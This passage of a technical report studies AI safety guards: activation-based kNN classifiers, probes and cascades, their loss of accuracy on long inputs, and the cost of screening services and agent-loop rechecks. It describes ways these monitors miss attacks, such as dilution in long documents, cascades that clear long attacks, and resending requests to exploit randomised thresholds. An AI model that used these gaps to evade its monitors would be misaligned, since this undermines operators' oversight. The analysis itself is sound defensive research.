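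- A language model reads each example after an instruction that describes the classification task. kNNGuard keeps the activations of the last token at nine evenly spaced layers.
- It standardises each number by subtracting the bank's average and dividing by the bank's standard deviation.
- For a new prompt, it does the same and finds the 13 nearest examples at each layer. They vote "safe" or "unsafe", and closer examples count more. If nine of the 13 are unsafe and all are equally close, the layer's score is 9/13, or 0.69.
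- It averages the nine layers' scores, giving more weight to layers where the safe and unsafe examples are further apart.

Because a protected model normally reads a user's prompt without kNNGuard's opening instruction, kNNGuard usually needs a separate pass through a model, while a probe on the protected model can reuse activations the model has already computed. But an operator can use any open model for kNNGuard's check.

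Ronchetti ran the activation branch on harmful and harmless prompts from Aegis 2.0, with two open models of about 4 billion parameters. The bank contained only examples of up to 256 tokens. Averaged over the two models, the AUROC was 0.742 on prompts of that length, 0.682 on prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens and 0.554 on longer ones. With Gemma, one of the models, it was 0.521 on prompts over 1,000 tokens, hardly better than guessing.

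One cause is that activations drift as the text gets longer. The last token's activations summarise far more text in a 3,000-token prompt than in a 100-token one, and they end up in a different region. Their nearest neighbours in a bank of short examples are then a poor guide to whether the prompt is harmful, and standardising them with averages from short text distorts them further.

Ronchetti measured the drift on the answer-checking inputs from HaluBench using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. On one model, the average of the bank's short harmless examples had a similarity of 0.840 to new short harmless inputs, but only 0.179 to medium-length ones and 0.255 to long ones. On the other model, the figures were 0.910, 0.063 and 0.248.

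Length may not be the only reason for these drops. The short examples in the bank all came from just one of HaluBench's six collections, and the longer test inputs may well have come largely from the others, which differ in subject and style. The similarity also recovered slightly between medium and long inputs, which length alone would not obviously produce. Ronchetti didn't report the same measurement for Aegis 2.0.

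The first fix gives kNNGuard a second bank of examples longer than 512 tokens, with its own averages and layer weights. Prompts of up to 256 tokens go to the short bank and all others to the long one. This raised the AUROC on long Aegis prompts from 0.554 to 0.722 and did not change results on short prompts. A single bank mixing short and long examples reached only 0.672 and made results on short prompts slightly worse, because its averages fitted neither group.

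The second repair addresses dilution. A detector that reads only the last token can miss one harmful sentence, because the activations there have to represent the whole prompt. The model has already calculated activations at the earlier tokens, so Ronchetti also read them at every 256th token, scored each reading against the bank and averaged the two highest scores. This window pooling raised the AUROC to 0.828. Taking only the highest score gave 0.815.

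Unlike splitting the text into chunks, window pooling keeps the earlier context, because the reading at token 1,024 comes from a model that has read everything up to that point. Window pooling also needs no extra pass through the model. An unsafe sentence that ends at token 900 affects the reading at token 1,024, before thousands of harmless tokens can follow it.

The repaired score is higher than the original 0.742 on short prompts, but the prompts differ, so this doesn't show that long text is now easier. kNNGuard's truncating text encoder scored 0.894 on the same long prompts. The repairs narrowed the gap between the activation branch and this much simpler method but didn't close it. The Aegis prompts probably suit the encoder because they are harmful throughout. The encoder would cut off a harmful passage planted near the end of a harmless document, while the activation branch might detect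 it, but the audit didn't test this.

Checking an answer against a long passage remained difficult. On short HaluBench inputs, the activation branch had an AUROC of 0.994. On medium inputs, it recovered to 0.853 with the mixed bank but reached only 0.649 with the separate long bank, perhaps because many medium inputs are shorter than anything in that bank. On inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, the long bank raised the AUROC only from 0.556 to 0.607, and window pooling lowered it again to 0.562.

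Pooling didn't help because the answer comes at the end of each HaluBench input. Readings from partway through the passage came before the model had seen the answer, so they couldn't show whether it was right. Only the last reading could, and by then the relevant sentence might be thousands of tokens back. If the question and answer came before the passage, every reading could reflect both, but Ronchetti didn't try this.

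The longest inputs in the audit had about 6,500 tokens, less than a hundredth as long as those in the Gemini tests. It is not known whether a bank of long examples would still work at several hundred thousand tokens, and an operator would first have to find a hundred labelled examples of that length.

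## What it costs to check everything

A probe adds almost no compute to a request, because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. An operator without access to those activations has to run a separate guard over the text. The compute this takes depends on how many tokens the guard processes, which is often more than the document contains.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose an operator splits a text of L tokens into N chunks without overlap and sends each to a guard that takes its policy in a prompt. If the policy prompt has P tokens, the guard reads it N times, so the total is

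L + N × P

A 100,000-token contract splits into 196 chunks of up to 512 tokens. If a 500-token policy prompt is added to each chunk, the guard processes 100,000 + 196 × 500 = 198,000 tokens, and almost half of them are copies of the policy. A small encoder such as Prompt Guard 2 takes no policy prompt, so it processes only the contract's 100,000 tokens.

An overlap of o tokens adds another (N − 1) × o. For the same contract and policy prompt:

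| Chunk length (tokens) | Overlap | Chunks | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | none | 782 | 491,000 |
| 512 | none | 196 | 198,000 |
| 512 | 256 | 390 | about 395,000 |
| 8,000 | none | 13 | 106,500 |

Reading the whole contract in one pass takes only 100,500 tokens, but each token requires more computation. A language model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. One pass over the contract needs about 5 billion comparisons in each attention head, while the 196 chunks together need about 100 million. The rest of the model's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so splitting nearly doubles it. Splitting can therefore reduce total computation on very long inputs but increase it on shorter ones. In both cases, splitting almost doubles the price for an operator who pays a flat rate per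 token.

Running the chunks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Going by Meta's timing of 92.4 milliseconds per 512 tokens, the 86M encoder would take about 18 seconds to check 196 chunks one at a time on one processor. With 196 processors it would finish in about a tenth of a second, but the operator would still pay for 18 seconds of processor time.

### What the services charge

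Microsoft bills its screening service by the text record, a unit of up to 1,000 characters. An input of 7,500 characters counts as 8 records, according to *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide to Azure costs, gives a price of $0.38 per 1,000 records for all the text features, including Prompt Shields, and LiteLLM uses the same figure in its sample configuration. A million tokens of English is about 4 million characters, or 4,000 records, so checking it costs about $1.52. Zarfati (2023), in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, announced the service at $0.75 per 1,000 records, about twice the $0.38 price.

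AWS charges separately for each kind of check. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) set the price of content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each, or $0.60 per million tokens. A filter for topics the operator wants to ban costs another $0.60. The euro prices in *Amazon Bedrock pricing* are higher. Filters for content, banned topics and sensitive information together cost about €2.76 per million tokens, while simple word filters are free.

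Google Cloud's *Model Armor* page lists $0.10 per million tokens after a free allowance of 2 million a month.

| Service | Per million tokens of English | 100,000-token contract |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M on Groq | $0.04 | $0.004 |
| Model Armor | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Bedrock Guardrails, content filters only (2024 price) | $0.60 | $0.06 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | $1.52 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reading the input | $10.00 | $1.00 |

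Even the most expensive of these checks adds only about 15% to the cost of GPT-6 Astra's input. If the protected model's input cost a tenth as much, the Azure check would cost more than the input itself.

Paying per token doesn't guarantee that the whole input gets checked. Model Armor's injection filter can't cover a million-token input in one call, so the operator has to split the input and make several calls.

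Rounding makes small chunks more expensive to check. A 128-token chunk has about 512 characters, but Azure bills it as a full record, so an operator who sent the contract in 782 such chunks would pay for 782 records instead of 400. LiteLLM splits only at the 10,000-character limit, so rounding adds very little to the bill. LiteLLM also stops submitting chunks once one is flagged, but this saves little because nearly all documents are harmless. It logs an estimate of what the checks cost but doesn't count it towards a team's budget, so a sudden rise in screening costs won't trigger a spending cap.

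Turbo360 suggests several ways to lower the bill. One is to store verdicts under a hash of the content, which works well when many employees attach the same document, provided the operator discards the stored verdicts whenever the guard or policy changes. Another is to truncate or summarise long inputs where the full text isn't needed, but in a security check this saves money by leaving text unchecked. Turbo360 also advises limiting Prompt Shields to "user-controlled inputs". Taken literally, this would exclude retrieved web pages, which the user doesn't control and which are the main source of planted instructions.

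### How delay adds up

If the guard has to finish before the protected model starts, the user waits while it checks every chunk. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes how the company's gateway, AISIX, splits long text into pieces of at most 10,000 characters and sends them to Azure one after another. AISIX never truncates text, and it sets no limit on the number of pieces and no overall deadline. The total delay is roughly the number of pieces multiplied by the time per call.

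The 100,000-token contract has about 400,000 characters, so it takes 40 calls. If each takes 200 milliseconds, the user waits 8 seconds. A million-token input takes 400 calls and 80 seconds. API7's example sets a 3-second timeout on each call, so 40 slow calls could take almost two minutes without any timing out.

More calls also make it more likely that one will fail, and by default AISIX blocks the request if Azure fails or times out. Suppose one call in 1,000 fails, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is 3.9% for the contract (1 − 0.999^40) and 33% for the million-token input. An operator can set AISIX to let requests through after a failure, but then long inputs are the most likely to go through partly unchecked.

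Sending all 40 pieces at once would cut the wait to the time of the slowest call, but Azure would still bill 400 records. Turning on Azure's check for hate, violence and similar content would add 40 calls and 400 records.

### Re-checking in agent loops

An AI agent works in steps, and each step adds text to its history, such as a search result or the contents of a file. The protected model normally receives the whole history again at every step. The operator has to decide whether the guard should too.

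Take an agent that runs for n = 50 steps and adds d = 4,000 tokens at each. A guard that checks the whole history reads 4,000 tokens at step 1, 8,000 at step 2 and 200,000 at step 50. The sum is

d × n × (n + 1) / 2 = 4,000 × 1,275 = 5,100,000 tokens

If a task has n steps and each adds d tokens, a guard that checks only the new text reads n × d = 200,000 tokens. A guard that rereads everything at each step reads (n + 1) / 2 times as many, so the ratio grows with the length of the task.

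| What the guard checks | Tokens | Azure Prompt Shields | Model Armor | Calls of up to 10,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history at every step | 5.1 million | $7.75 | $0.51 | 2,060 |
| New text only | 200,000 | $0.30 | $0.02 | 100 |

If each call takes 200 milliseconds and the calls run one after another, checking the whole history would add about seven minutes to the task, compared with 20 seconds for checking only the new text.

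API7 offers a `latest_turn` setting for Azure's content moderation that reduces the amount of text to check by dropping system messages and any history the model has already answered. A separate setting selects which of the remaining messages to check, and by default it selects only user messages. An operator running an agent has to change that default, because most of an agent's new text arrives as tool results.

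A guard that checks only new text misses harm that is spread over several steps. If step 2 describes the smoke alarm in the hallway and step 42 asks whether the tenant can take it down, the guard never checks the two together. The operator also loses the chance to recheck text that got through while the scanner was failing. Rechecking text that the guard misjudged is less useful, since the guard will probably return the same verdict.

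A guard that checks new text at every step and the whole history at every tenth step reads 800,000 tokens, less than a sixth of what it would read by checking the whole history at every step. An operator could also run the whole-history check only before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

Prompt caching makes rereading the history cheaper. The provider stores the model's computations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. This works well for an agent's history if each step only adds to the end. Google Cloud's price table for Gemini 4 lists cache reads separately, apparently at $0.20 per million tokens against $4.00 for fresh input. If a guard ran at those prices, the fifty-step task would cost $1.78 (200,000 fresh tokens and 4.9 million cached ones) instead of $20.40. Google will also charge for writing to the cache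 from January 2027, which would raise the $1.78 somewhat. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built also relies on caching.

Caching can also help with chunks if the policy comes before the text and the service caches prompts that short. If repeated tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price, the 198,000 tokens for the contract would cost about as much as 105,000 uncached tokens.

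Caching doesn't lower the Azure bill, because Microsoft charges for every record submitted. It doesn't improve detection either, because a guard that reads a 200,000-token history from the cache still classifies it as one long input. An unsafe sentence in that history is as diluted as it would be without caching.

A probe largely avoids the choice, because the activations of the new tokens already reflect the earlier steps.

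### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks everything and passes doubtful cases to an expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs c1 per input, the expensive one costs c2, and a share e of inputs goes on to the expensive one, the average cost per input is

c1 + e × c2

If the smaller classifier is a probe, c1 is close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. Their estimate omits the part of the separate classifier's per-token work that grows with input length, so the gap is wider on long documents.

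Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds, τ1 and τ2:

- If the probe's score is τ1 or lower, the system labels the input safe.
- If the score is between τ1 and τ2, a Gemini model decides.
- If the score is τ2 or higher, the system labels the input unsafe.

The threshold search starts with Gemini deciding every case. It then hands cases over to the probe from both ends of the probe's score range, always taking the group that adds the least error for each Gemini call saved. Sometimes this lowers the error, because the probe is right about a case that Gemini gets wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than Gemini alone. The band between the thresholds doesn't have to be symmetrical, which matters because the error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

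Paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe achieved a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The saving is much more certain than the lower error, for which the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and the researchers warn against reading much into how the settings rank. They also varied the thresholds on the test data, which can make results look better than they are, although they argue that this isn't a problem here.

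The paper is less clear about the share of inputs that went to Flash, giving about 8% for the most accurate setting in one place and about 3% in another. If those inputs were of average length, 8% would mean about a twelfth of Flash's cost and 3% about a thirty-third. The figure of one fiftieth may belong to a cheaper setting that still beat Flash.

Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the expensive classifier at every level of cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

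An operator with a fixed budget could reach an average cost between those of two settings by choosing randomly between them for each input. Kramár and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by resending a request until the random choice favors the attacker.

Anthropic's cascades use a single threshold for passing cases on. The cheap classifier can't refuse anything by itself, so it can afford many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues describe two such systems:

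| System | What checks everything | Share passed on | Computation (older pair of classifiers = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier alone | the exchange classifier | none | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | a smaller exchange classifier | about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | a probe | about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, the smaller classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one, which reads only 10% of exchanges. If the larger one's cost is 1, an average exchange costs 1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the figure the researchers report. The system is 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone, but a factor of 3 comes from switching to a newer, more efficient large classifier, and a factor of about 1.8 comes from the cascade. The cascade could not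 have saved more than a factor of 3 over the newer classifier, because the smaller one still reads everything at a third of the cost.

The production system removes that floor by using a probe. Almost all of its compute goes to running the more compute-intensive classifier on 5.5% of traffic, and 0.43 / 0.055 is about 8, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report over the two-stage cascade. The system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone. For exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

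The researchers ran the cheaper system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores requests without affecting users. It flagged 500 requests per million, compared with about 360 for the two-stage cascade, so it may refuse slightly more ordinary requests.

### What a cascade can't recover

In a cascade, the high-compute classifier never runs on an input that the low-compute one has cleared. The cascade therefore can't catch a larger share of attacks than the low-compute classifier flags or passes on, however good the high-compute one is.

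A cascade can't catch attacks that its first stage clears, and on long inputs this limit can be severe. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short text missed 87.9% of long attacks. A cascade that put this probe in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash and cleared the same inputs could catch at most 12.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash alone caught about 94%. With the rolling probe the researchers selected, the cascade could catch up to 97%.

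Lowering τ1 would send more long attacks to the expensive classifier, but this helps only if the probe scores them higher than harmless long documents. The mean probe barely separates the two, so a threshold low enough to send the attacks on would also send on almost every long document, and the saving would disappear.

Good results on ordinary traffic are weak evidence about long inputs, because long inputs are a small part of that traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also report that a probe cascade beat a small classifier while using a hundredth of the computation, but they cut every exchange in that comparison to at most 20,000 tokens.

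Long inputs also distort the cost figures. Suppose 990 of 1,000 requests have 2,000 tokens each and the other 10 have 500,000 each. If the cheap classifier passes on 50 of the short requests and all 10 long ones, the expensive classifier gets 6% of the requests but 73% of the tokens. An operator who budgeted from the 6% would underestimate the expensive classifier's bill by a factor of about twelve.

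An operator can measure how many attacks the cheap classifier misses by planting known attacks in long documents and counting, for each range of lengths, how many it sends to the expensive classifier. If it sends too few, the operator can send every input above a certain length straight to the expensive classifier. In the example, this would add no cost because all ten long documents already go there. With a probe that clears nearly all long documents, it would raise the cost about fiftyfold, from 100,000 tokens to 5.1 million.
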